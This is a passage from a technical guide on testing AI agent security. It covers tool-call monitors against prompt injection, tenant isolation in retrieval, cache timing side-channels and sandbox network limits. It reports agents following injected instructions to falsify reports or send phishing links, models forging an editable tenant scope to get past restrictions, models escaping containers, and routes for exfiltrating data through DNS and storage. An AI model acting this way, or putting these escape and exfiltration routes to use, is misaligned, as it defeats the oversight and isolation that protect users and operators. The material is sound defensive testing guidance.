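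The last column matters because a denial message does not prove that nothing happened. A service might write a record before returning an error. An *effect-based oracle* judges a test by what changed or left the system, regardless of the reply or the model's text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found the opposite mistake in 23 of 69 runs that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks under one of its policies. In those 23, the scorer had counted attempted calls that the policy had denied. The other 46 involved only the text of the agent's answer.

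*Causality Laundering* examines how a denial can itself leak information. If the record service replies "forbidden" for a real Birch customer and "not found" for an invented one, an Alder employee can work out who Birch's customers are.

A set of direct tests can be fairly small. *SecureClaw* (2026) used 29 scenarios, including altered authorization data, replayed requests and mismatched sessions. Its monitor denied all 25 hostile requests and accepted all 4 legitimate ones. If the monitor's verdict is deterministic, repeating the same tests adds little, and trying a new kind of disguise is more useful. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that an external monitor removed no file outside its permitted scope in 1,350 trials, and rightly describes this as a result about correctness, not an estimate of robustness.

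### Four monitors and 33 attack variants

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much a monitor's quality matters. Their environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools only read data, for example from email or a database, and the hostile text enters through them. The other seven have effects, such as sending email, deleting files or changing the setting of an industrial machine. An effect-based oracle converts each call's arguments to a standard form and determines, independently of the defence under test, whether the user's request authorized the action.

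The simplest of the four monitors is an allow-list, which checks only the tool's name. The next two also check the arguments, one naively and the other with defenses against disguised arguments. The strictest permits only the specific actions the task needs and restricts where confidential data may go.

The team first tested which of 33 working attack variants each monitor would admit in isolation. Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran the same tasks as agents, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence.

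| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks executed, 1.5B model | Attacks executed, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The real-model runs showed no difference between the naive and hardened checks, although the naive checks would admit three times as many variants. The models followed fixed attack texts and did not try different encodings of the arguments. Someone who tested only with a model would have concluded that hardening the checks had no benefit.

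With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger model in 84%. The monitor let through 2 of the smaller model's attacks and 12 of the larger model's. All 14 came from the same task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a pressure report that the agent was supposed to write. Each of the 13 tasks had 12 of the 156 episodes, so the larger model apparently falsified the report every time. Those 12 attacks make up its 7.7% success rate, which would change with the mix of tasks even if the monitor stayed the same.

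The monitor also helped the smaller model complete more tasks when there were no attacks. Its completion rate rose from 50% without a monitor to 71% with the strictest one, which blocked unauthorized calls that the model made by mistake. The larger model completed 99% of tasks either way.

Several limitations make the near-zero rates less convincing. The strictest monitor's permissions are the same as the oracle's list of authorized actions, so the two agree partly by design. The oracle also counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, and 13% of the smaller model's attack episodes ended in output that nobody could classify. Two of the researchers labelled 200 episodes by hand to check the rule for identifying the attacker's proposals, and each agreed with the rule at least 96% of the time. This makes gross errors in the proposal counts unlikely, but it provides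 little evidence about models larger than 7B or attackers who adapt.

The rest of the study still runs the tools, monitors and oracle as working code, but it simulates the model with a formula that determines whether the model obeys. The most useful simulated case hardly needs the formula, because it assumes a fully compromised model, effectively a script, that always obeys and tries every attack in the library. This model succeeded in 92% of episodes against both the allow-list and the naive checks, in 62% against the hardened checks and in 23% against task-bound permissions. The 23% corresponds to three of 13 tasks, whereas tests with the real models had exposed only one. None of the most severe actions got past the task-bound monitor.

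Other simulated results assume that obedience rises with the strength of an attack. The team's own measurements on the 1.5B model contradict this, since obedience fell from 50% at the third of six levels to 4% at the fourth. A simulation of missing rules does not depend on that assumption. With the compromised model, average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 when the strictest policy was complete and 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent.

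### ToolFence

Researchers could list the authorized actions for each task in advance in the 13-task study, but the maker of a support assistant cannot do this for requests that nobody anticipated. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) generates the permissions from the user's request.

An isolated model reads the request and the trusted tool definitions, but no outside content, and writes a set of capabilities. Each capability specifies a tool, its kind of effect, the number of permitted uses and a *binding* for every argument. A binding can require an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require a value from a particular field of a particular tool's output, or leave the argument free. Ordinary code then compares each call with the capabilities. If a user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the code allows one such payment but rejects a second payment to BillPay or a $100 payment to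 anyone else.

The bindings address within-tool hijacking, Li and colleagues' term for an attack that keeps the expected tool and changes only an argument. Of AgentDojo's 629 pairs of user task and attack, they found that 524 need an extra tool, 85 only change arguments, and 20 fit neither description. A list of permitted tools cannot stop the 85 attacks that only change arguments. On a different benchmark, with Llama3.3-70B, removing the binding checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

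With Qwen3-max as the agent, the main results were:

| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (hostile text in tool output) | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB (tool output and stored memories) | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox (hostile tool descriptions) | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% | 29.4% |

On AgentDojo without attacks, task completion fell only from 66.3% to 64.3% with the defence. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as without a defence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. No AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they used only six fixed templates. AgentLAB is harder because its attacks spread instructions across several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary step.

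Li and colleagues also tested the permissions more directly, on recorded and constructed calls. When a grant specified only the tool, it admitted about 89% of unauthorized calls. Adding the source of each argument reduced this to 80–85%. Adding the stage of the task reduced it to 40–45%, and adding a use limit reduced it to 6% on one benchmark and zero on the other. The last two drops depend partly on how many repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage the team had added to the test. None of these grants rejected a legitimate call. The five unauthorized calls still admitted with all the restrictions in place came from one task, where the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord.

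Unlike the hand-written monitor, ToolFence may let another model grant a capability that a call needs but the initial set omits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reviewer can approve permissions that are too broad. In the Llama3.3-70B experiment, removing such grants lowered attack success only from 5.1% to 4.8% but reduced task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. The grants therefore seem worthwhile against those attacks, but because of them ToolFence as a whole is not independent of models in the sense defined earlier. A tester can fix a set of capabilities and check the code with direct calls, but also needs to measure the error rates of the models that write and extend the set.

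### Harm through permitted actions

In the falsified pressure report, the agent used the right tool on the right file, and only the text it wrote was false. A monitor could detect this only if it had access to the true pressure. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) states the general limit that enforcement cannot correct a permission the policy deliberately granted. The monitor in *Instruction Self-Arbitration* never allowed a deletion outside its scope, but attackers still induced deletions within that scope in 31 of 42 trials.

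Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE, which checks where the value of each sensitive argument came from. In 23, the agent did harm without a tool call, by recommending in its reply a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a phishing link, and the agent did so before sending the summary. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice as the recipient.

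The other seven attacks exploited values that the user had left to outside content. A stricter rule for such values can also block legitimate requests. In a test without any attack, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill by following the instructions in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written, so the number's origin could not show whether it was genuine.

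Finer rules can prevent some of the remaining failures. *SecureClaw* found 3 cases in 629 where the type of action was permitted but the attacker had chosen its target, and it recommends tying permissions to specific people and objects. The maker of the Alder and Birch assistant could have it choose from approved refund messages instead of writing its own, which would prevent false promises but make its replies stiffer.

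People can review some of the remaining calls. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a reviewer checked any action with a significant effect once the agent had read untrusted text. With the strictest monitor in place, this review cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and required 0.57 reviews per ordinary task. The reviewer was also simulated, using a formula that assumed a reviewer catches 90% of bad calls when fresh and fewer when busy.

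Direct tests should include these harmful but permitted calls. The tester sends a false refund promise to a real Alder customer's test mailbox, expects the gateway to allow it, and records the result. The maker can then use the list of attacks that only the model or a reviewer can stop to choose goals for the adversarial model tests.

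## Testing separation between customers and permissions in retrieval

A tester can check whether the record service gives Birch's records to an Alder employee by sending it forbidden calls without going through the model. Birch's data can also reach Alder without a record lookup, through the stored text the assistant searches, its memory of earlier conversations or its cached results. Each of these stores needs its own test.

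### Tenant isolation and authorization within a tenant

*Tenant isolation* means that no session belonging to one tenant can obtain another tenant's data, whatever the user's role. Authorization within a tenant determines which of that tenant's records each employee may read. An Alder administrator can give a colleague more access to Alder's records, but nobody at Alder can grant access to Birch's. A system can enforce one without the other. For example, it might check that a user's role allows reading tickets and then return tickets from the wrong company.

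Authorization within a tenant becomes harder when several people share a conversation. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must respect the access permissions of every participant. If an Alder supervisor and a trainee share a chat, a file that only the supervisor may open should stay out of the chat.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, define isolation in the "for every output" form. Let E(p) be the set of tenants that user p may access. Then for every sequence of tool calls σ in p's session, including one that an attacker chose,

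Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

For an Alder employee, E(p) contains only Alder. For one of the maker's engineers, who helps both clients, E(p) contains Alder and Birch, so the definition allows the assistant to read Birch's records while the engineer is working on an Alder ticket.

Baig and colleagues tested this weakness with eight model configurations. In one version of the system, the tool took the tenant as an argument and the service correctly checked it against the caller's credential. When the prompt gave a plausible pretext, the models made an out-of-scope request in 26 of 41 trials, and the service returned the data all 26 times. Without the argument, the models could not name another tenant in a tool call, but in 12 of 56 trials they got around the restriction by forging the stored scope, which they could edit. Baig and colleagues' full design prevents this by taking the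 scope from a signed credential.

### How retrieval works and where it can lose the tenant

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means finding stored text that bears on a question and adding it to the model's input. For the support assistant, it has six steps:

1. *Ingest.* A connector copies tickets and help documents from each client's systems.
2. *Split.* Code cuts each document into short passages, or chunks.
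3. *Embed.* An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. *Index.* A database stores the vectors with the text and labels such as the tenant and the permitted readers.
5. *Search.* The application embeds the question and looks for the nearest vectors.
6. *Insert.* The harness copies the best few chunks into the model's input.

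If a document gets the wrong label at the first step, every later filter will apply that wrong label, even if the filter itself works correctly. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes a retrieval defence that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the document labels were wrong. Each chunk must also inherit its document's label when the code splits the text.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists separate namespaces, built-in tenant objects, partition keys and row-level security as ways to separate tenants in a database. It also warns that an attacker can recover approximate text from vectors, so a stolen backup can disclose tickets even if it contains only vectors.

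The search step ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as follows, where q is the question, u the user, d a document from the collection D, θ a relevance threshold and P the access policy:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

The application can also lose track of the tenant outside these six steps.

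| Place | How the error happens | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Index filter | One search route omits the filter, or a chunk has no tenant label | Every search route as each tenant, with an unlabelled chunk in the index |
| Cache of answers or search results | The cache key contains the question but not the tenant | The same question from both tenants, in both orders |
| Conversation memory | All users' memories sit in one pool | A fact told by one tenant, requested by the other |
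| Background jobs | A job runs under a service account, with no employee's login to limit it | The job's output, as seen by each tenant |
| Logs and traces | Full prompts go to a store with looser permissions | A search of the logs for the other tenant's text |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes the cache error and notes that an agent may pass the wrong tenant's data on in later tool calls. A *semantic cache* is even riskier because it reuses an answer when a new question only resembles an old one. Adding the user's identity to the cache key prevents reuse between users, according to *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), but the cache then saves less work. For memory, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures stopped one user's entries from reaching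 another: separate stores, a filter on the owner, or an ownership check on the search results.

### How often unfiltered retrieval leaks

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat made the clearest recent measurement of leakage in retrieval. They created three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They compared four configurations, which combined retrieval with or without a permission check and an agent loop running on the client or the server. In each configuration, 300 probes used one tenant's identity to ask about another tenant's documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned even one unauthorized chunk, whatever the model did with it.

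The permission check reduced the share of probes that leaked data from 98–100% to zero and added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The result was the same wherever the loop ran, but a client that runs its own loop could call a search endpoint that has no check. Another 90 probes contained prompt injections. Without the check, 62% to 80% of these leaked data through ordinary relevance ranking. None leaked data when the check was on.

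The near-100% figure applies to queries about another tenant's documents when no filter exists, and does not measure how many deployed systems lack a filter. The zero result depends on documents being labelled correctly and each login being matched to the right tenant. Because the experiment used a mock login service, it could not reveal errors in that matching.

Even a large set of probes can miss a rare fault. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a bug in an application's filter leaked data in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, while filtering inside the database engine leaked none. If a fault affects 0.2% of queries at random, the probability that 300 queries all miss it is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. A tester would need roughly 1,500 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Listing the code's search routes and testing each one is more efficient than sending more random questions.

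### The two-tenant canary test

A *canary* is a unique, harmless marker that a tester plants in data to make any leak recognizable. For the Alder and Birch assistant, the test could run as follows:

1. **Plant.** Create test users at both companies and give each company documents on the same topics, so that Birch's passage would rank highly for an Alder question if the filter were missing. Put a different random string in each ticket, help document and customer record, so that a leaked string identifies its source. Upload everything through the real ingestion route.
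2. **Query the index directly.** Search as each tenant without the model. Birch's user must find Birch's canary, and Alder's user must not. Check titles, identifiers and result counts as well as the text.
3. **Repeat through the cache.** Ask a question as Birch, then immediately ask the same question as Alder, and reverse the order with a new question. Reword it as well if the cache is semantic.
4. **Repeat through memory.** Tell the assistant a canary fact as a Birch user, end the session and ask for the fact as Alder.
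5. **Run the background jobs.** Then search their output, the logs and the traces for both companies' canaries.
6. **Delete.** Remove one Birch document and restrict another to a single reader. Repeat the searches as Birch users who should no longer find them.

As in the direct tool-call tests, step 2 includes a request that should succeed, to rule out a broken index. Even a working index can return almost nothing if the database first picks the closest chunks from all tenants and then removes the forbidden ones. When Arceo and Narsing tested this arrangement, the share of relevant chunks among the first five results fell from 100% with 100 chunks in the index to 0.2% with 50,000.

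A system can also pass a memory test because it has nothing to return. *MemArena* (2026) recorded 5,475 requests for facts that the requester should not receive, and 4,202 of them produced no leak. This was mainly because the systems did not have the facts, rather than because they applied a permission. A memory system that retains more facts could therefore leak more under the same rules.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a useful way to locate a memory leak. The testers planted private facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-finished loan application called "form.txt", and let an agent come across them during other work. They then searched for those facts in the input to the component that writes memories, the user's own memory store and other users' stores. A fact found only in the first two has not crossed between users, but it is in storage, where a faulty filter could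 expose it.

Deletion needs its own test because copies can remain after the original is deleted. OWASP recommends confirming that deleting or restricting a source document also removes or restricts it in the index and any retrieval cache. The benchmark *MemLeak* (2026) retracts a fact and then tests whether the agent can recover it from an image that it kept. A support assistant could fail this way if it deleted a customer's address but kept a screenshot of the order form that showed it.

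Some published tests of tenant isolation use only prompts. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) simulated three departments as tenants, and no attack prompt obtained another department's data. The paper rightly treats leaks through database credentials and shared logs as separate measures, because prompting the model doesn't test for either.

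### When the model declines to use a passage

Suppose an Alder employee asks about refunds and the search returns a Birch ticket, but the model answers using only Alder's documents. Under OWASP's guidance, the retriever still fails the test because the data "has already left the trust boundary". A developer might object that nobody at Alder saw the ticket.

The objection has some force when a company is assessing how much harm occurred. In deciding which customers to notify, the company should distinguish a passage that stayed in a prompt from a record that reached a stranger's mailbox. The test, however, checks whether the control works. Once the Birch ticket is in the input, only the model's behaviour keeps it out of the answer. The next employee's question might bring it out, or a hostile ticket might instruct the model to repeat everything in its input.

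Even if the model leaves the passage out of its answer, the passage may also have gone to the model provider's servers, the application's logs and the saved conversation. In June 2026, SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* described flaws in Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications. The most severe flaw, in the tracing system, let an attacker without a login set up a lasting channel that copied all messages and responses from any application within reach. A trace that includes the full prompt also contains the retrieved passages that the model left out of its answer. Another flaw let any user of the console preview any document without involving a model.

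Data can leak even when a search returns no forbidden passage. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) reconstructed hidden data from databases that never returned a forbidden row. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can run some searches over all rows and then apply its row-level security rules. A search that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, because the database checks the row before discarding it.

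An attacker can use this delay to test whether any hidden value lies in a given range, then halve the range and test again. Finding one number among a million takes about 20 tests, each repeated a few times to average out noise. By combining conditions, the attacker can then learn which values belong to the same row. Espiritu and Cash instead used ranking scores in the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, where the scores depend on statistics that include hidden documents.

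The canary test as described would miss this kind of leak. To detect it, a tester could compare how long an Alder search takes over a range containing only a Birch canary value with how long it takes over an empty range. The attack works only if users can send such queries and observe the times or scores, so a search tool with few options is less exposed. Giving each tenant its own index keeps other tenants' hidden rows out of the search.

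### Shared caches at the model provider

Response times can also reveal what other tenants have sent to the model. Many providers use *prompt caching*, which stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text. The second reply then starts sooner. If tenants share the cache, an attacker can guess a text, send it, and learn from the delay whether someone else sent it recently.

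Sharing caches between users saves computation. In one collection of chats examined by *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), the reuse rate was 25.5% between users and 7.1% within one user's own requests. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across users. Most providers have since separated their caches by account or organization.

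*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether that separation holds when customers go through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers. The experiment ran in November and December 2025 with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. In each trial, a simulated victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and a simulated attacker then sent one with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey compared the delay for the attacker's prompt with the delay for a fresh prompt and, where available, read the provider's count of cached tokens. He tested each provider under six arrangements of accounts and credentials, with 250 pairs of measurements in each. Tests within a single account confirmed that the method could detect caching.

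| Route between different accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the provider | None detected | None detected | None detected |
| OpenRouter's shared credentials | 100% cache hits, by token count | Clear timing difference | 4.8% cache hits, by token count |
| OpenRouter with each user's own key | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The providers' separation worked as designed, but the providers saw all of OpenRouter's customers as one organization. OpenAI's 4.8% is below the study's threshold for detection by token counts, which was 50% of requests. It is still evidence of sharing, because long random prompts would not match by accident. "None detected" is a weaker finding. Fahey required a p-value below 10⁻⁸ to infer sharing from timing, which reduces false positives but can miss a real effect. The direct test of Groq gave p = 0.008, although its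 token counts showed no sharing.

If the maker of the support assistant sends both clients' prompts through one account, it is in the same position as OpenRouter. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, recommend giving each group that needs isolation its own salt, which is a value mixed into the cache key. The application has to supply the salt because the provider cannot tell Alder's prompts from Birch's.

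An attacker can still detect a cache hit when the system delays the fast reply to hide it. Sun and Xiao found that a hit also lets the requests queued behind it finish sooner, so an attacker can time those instead. On one server running at up to half its capacity, an attacker could use a single probe to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. The probability of answering "cached" was at least 0.98 higher when the text was there than when it was not.

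To extend the canary test to this cache, the tester sends a long random text as Birch, sends it again as Alder, and compares the token counts and delays. The cache matches prompts from their first token, so a harness that starts every prompt with the client's name already keeps the two clients' prompts separate, provided that users cannot change that opening.

### The Asana incident

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server that let AI tools read and manage its customers' data. Asana's *MCP Server* page described it as an experimental beta offered "as is". According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, a bug apparently present since the first release could have shown users information from other organizations. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and notified potentially affected customers on 16 June. TechRadar's *Asana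 admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reported that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected.

The exposure was limited to the types of object each user had permission to see. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, interpreted this as incomplete access control, in which users could reach other customers' data, but only of the types they were permitted to see. If so, the server applied permissions within each customer's account but failed to isolate customers from one another. Asana attributed the exposure to a bug in its own code and ruled out a hack. No attacker or prompt injection was involved, so an adversarial model test would have been the wrong test. A model that resisted every hostile instruction would still have relayed whatever the server returned.

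Step 2 of the canary test, run against the MCP server with two test organizations, would probably have caught the bug before release, but Asana has not published enough detail to be sure. Its incident report did not explain the coding error, as Jessica Lyons noted in The Register. If the error was in a cache or a reused connection, for example, it might have appeared only when two organizations sent requests in quick succession, as in step 3.

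An Asana spokesperson promised Lyons a full report but did not answer questions about the bug, and UpGuard wrote that customers could request the report when it was finished. Asana has not said publicly whether any organization received another's data. It reported no sign that anyone had viewed another organization's data, but it asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that was not theirs.

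## Testing sandboxes and outbound network limits

The Alder and Birch assistant's fourth tool runs code. When an employee asks for the total of a refunds spreadsheet, the model writes a short program and the tool runs it in a sandbox. A gateway can check that the employee may use this tool, but it can't in general work out what a program will do. If an attacker's text in the spreadsheet steers the model, the attacker is effectively writing the program. A tester should therefore assume that hostile code is already running in the sandbox and find out what it can reach.

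### What a sandbox confines

A sandbox may confine four things, and it can succeed at one while failing at another:

- **Processes.** The program cannot take control of the host machine or interfere with another session.
- **Files.** The program reads and writes only the files it needs, and leaves nothing behind for the next session.
- **Network.** The program can contact only approved destinations.
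- **Credentials.** The program can use only the keys and permissions that the job requires.

The SandboxEval test suite covers much of this list. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), it tests whether untrusted code running in a framework for AI safety evaluations can leak data, change files without authorization or gain unwanted network access. Credentials need separate tests because a program can stay within every other limit and still misuse a key it legitimately holds.

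How well a sandbox confines processes depends on how it is built. A *container* gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Large cloud providers mostly use virtual machines or similar barriers, while many open-source agents run in ordinary containers.

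*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured whether models can break out of containers. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built 18 container environments, each with a known weakness such as a configuration mistake or an unpatched flaw. Each container ran inside a virtual machine that held a secret string in a file outside the container. A model counted as having escaped if it submitted that string. The models could run commands and were told to escape, but not which weakness was present.

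Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of its runs (the paper gives both 49% and 56%). It did well on the common configuration mistakes, but escaped in only 40% of runs at the third of five difficulty levels and in none at the top two. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped from every environment at least once in five attempts. Its token budget was 40 times as large, so the improvement is not entirely due to the model.

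These rates show that a capable model can exploit a known weakness, often for about a dollar per attempt in the original runs. They do not estimate how often a model would escape from a well-maintained container, because the team added the weaknesses on purpose and nobody was monitoring the runs. A low rate is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs and the older GPT-5 in 50%, although the containers were equally weak. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out.

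The models also found four unplanned ways out, including default login credentials on the surrounding virtual machine. The team had overlooked these even though they were specialists building a sandbox for escape experiments. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and to put a tightly restricted container inside it. But OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped hardened virtual machines, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026.

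### Every route out

A program that stays inside its virtual machine may still be able to send data out. The maker's claim about outbound traffic covers every route, so one open route disproves it. Blocking web connections still leaves at least three other routes to consider.

The first is the name lookup. Before a program connects to a website, it sends the site's name to a *resolver*, which uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numeric address. If the resolver has not already stored the address, it queries a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore see the name, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Since the program chooses the name, the query can carry data out, and the response can carry instructions back. The resolver is often a trusted machine outside the sandbox, so a rule against contacting unknown machines may not apply to it.

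Files can also leave through a permitted storage service. A sandbox that may save files to a cloud storage service can usually reach the network address shared by all of that service's customers, including the attacker. Unless something also restricts which accounts the program can use, it can save Alder's files in the attacker's account.

An allowlisted domain has the same weakness if the site accepts uploads. In the Anthropic incident described earlier, the files went to the attacker's account on an approved site. An allowlist usually specifies a host, but the maker's claim also depends on whose account receives the data.

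Data may also leave after the program has finished, for example if its output contains an image link that the user's browser fetches. Testing that route requires running the rest of the application.

### AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a sandbox of this kind called AgentCore Code Interpreter. Customers choose how much network access it gets. AWS originally described one option, Sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

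The security company BeyondTrust (2026) tested that description by starting a listener on the internet that would record any lookup of a unique name. Without using a model, it then ran a command in the sandbox that tried to contact that name. The command appeared to fail, but the listener had received the lookup.

A tester who read only the command's output would have recorded a pass because the connection failed, even though the lookup had already left by another route. To test an outbound limit, the tester has to observe from outside the boundary, where an attacker would receive the data.

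Observation from inside the sandbox can also wrongly suggest that queries are getting out. If a program in the sandbox looks up a famous website and gets an address, the resolver may have answered from its cache without sending anything out. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same AgentCore route and avoided this error. Its researchers noticed that the sandbox could reach S3, Amazon's storage service, which suggested that it could look up names. They looked up an AWS address that they expected to work, then Google's, and finally a name in a domain they controlled. Their server logged the last query immediately, and they confirmed that it came from an Amazon address.

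BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so in October the researchers showed that they could control the sandbox interactively through lookups alone. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April.

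Before that final fix, AWS said the service was "operating as expected", because sandbox mode allowed access to S3 and programs needed name lookups to find it. AWS advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, in which the sandbox joins a virtual private cloud, a network the customer configures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reported that AWS regarded the behaviour as intended functionality, not a vulnerability.

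This explains why the sandbox needed some lookups, but not why it needed to look up names unrelated to AWS. The original description, which said the sandbox had no external access, was still inaccurate. AWS rated the finding's severity at 7.5 on a standard ten-point scale. Its *Resource management* documentation now describes the sandbox as having "limited external network access to AWS services".

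In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) retested the service on 26 April by running the same kinds of lookup and connection from inside each network mode.

| Network mode | Looks up outside names | Connects to outside sites |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox, after the fix | No | No, apart from S3 |
| VPC, with default lookups | Yes | No |
| VPC, with a DNS firewall | No | No |

Sandbox mode could still reach S3 after it stopped resolving outside names, so S3 access did not require unrestricted DNS lookups. The VPC result is more worrying because AWS had recommended that mode. Gebala's network had no route to the internet, but Amazon's resolver still resolved outside names. AWS noted that customers can control lookups in VPC mode, but they have to configure that control themselves. In Gebala's test, a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's names stopped the outside lookups.

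Gebala observed the tests only from inside the environment and did not set up a listener. His results for Sandbox mode agree with BeyondTrust's statement that the route is closed. The VPC finding is strong evidence that a route is open, but it does not demonstrate a leak.

A configuration check would miss this problem. AWS's automated rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks Public and Sandbox modes as non-compliant. It checks the chosen mode without inspecting traffic, so by its published criteria it would accept the VPC setup that still resolved external domain names.

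Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lesson went beyond one bug, because perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. Gebala's comparison supports only part of this claim. The same perimeter stopped the lookups once someone configured it correctly, but permitted storage remained open, and no rule about names can determine whose storage account a program is using.

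### Why the attached role set the size of the loss

An open route does not determine how much an attacker can take. In AWS, code acts through a *role*, an identity with a set of permissions. The Code Interpreter's role determines which other AWS resources its programs can use. The data within an attacker's reach is therefore

data in the session ∪ data the role can read

If the sandbox's role has no read permissions, a hostile spreadsheet could expose little more than its own contents and any other files in the session. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the role could read the test account's storage. The researchers listed the storage areas, then extracted invented customer records, service keys and revenue figures that nobody had uploaded to the sandbox.

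Developers could easily create roles with too much access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the account and had full access to the account's databases and stored secrets. One role can also serve several parts of AgentCore that need different access. For example, a gateway that connects to outside services may need a stored password, while a program that adds up refunds does not.

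The description of the sandbox may have made this worse. Unit 42 observed that, because they trusted the word "sandbox", customers often gave these interpreters powerful roles that they would never have given to an interpreter with public network access. Code in the sandbox could also read the role's temporary credentials, so an attacker could send out the credentials as well as the data. In a second report, *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Unit 42 warned that broad AgentCore permissions could let an attacker gain further privileges.

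If the support assistant runs every job under one role that can read both clients' files, a hostile spreadsheet at Alder could expose Birch's refunds even if the record service checks every request correctly. The maker could instead have the harness copy only the spreadsheet the job needs into the sandbox and give the role no permissions. Jobs that have to fetch their own files could run under a separate role for each client.

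### A checklist by route

The tester first lists every sandbox in use. Gebala found that AWS's built-in interpreter appeared in the web console but not in the list returned by the API, so an automated inventory could miss it. The tester then submits a harmless program directly to the code tool, under the same role and settings as a real job. The program contains no customer data and uses a different random marker for each outbound route.

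| Route or limit | What the program tries | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | Look up a name never used before, in a domain the tester owns | The log of that domain's name server |
| Direct connections | Contact the tester's server by name and by numeric address, using several protocols | The server's connection log |
| Permitted storage | Save a marker in an outside test account, first with the sandbox's role and then with that account's own key | The outside account |
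| Allowlisted domains | Upload a marker to a separate test account on each site that accepts uploads | That account |
| Internal services | Contact services the job does not need, such as the record service | Those services' logs |
| Role permissions | Read a canary file belonging to the other client | The program's output and the storage access log |
| Files | Read a canary outside the job's folder, and leave a marker behind | The program's output and the next session's files |
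| Host machine | Read a canary file placed on the host | The program's output |

The storage test uses two sets of credentials because restricting the sandbox's role may not stop a program that uses a different key. In the Anthropic incident, the attacker's instructions included such a key.

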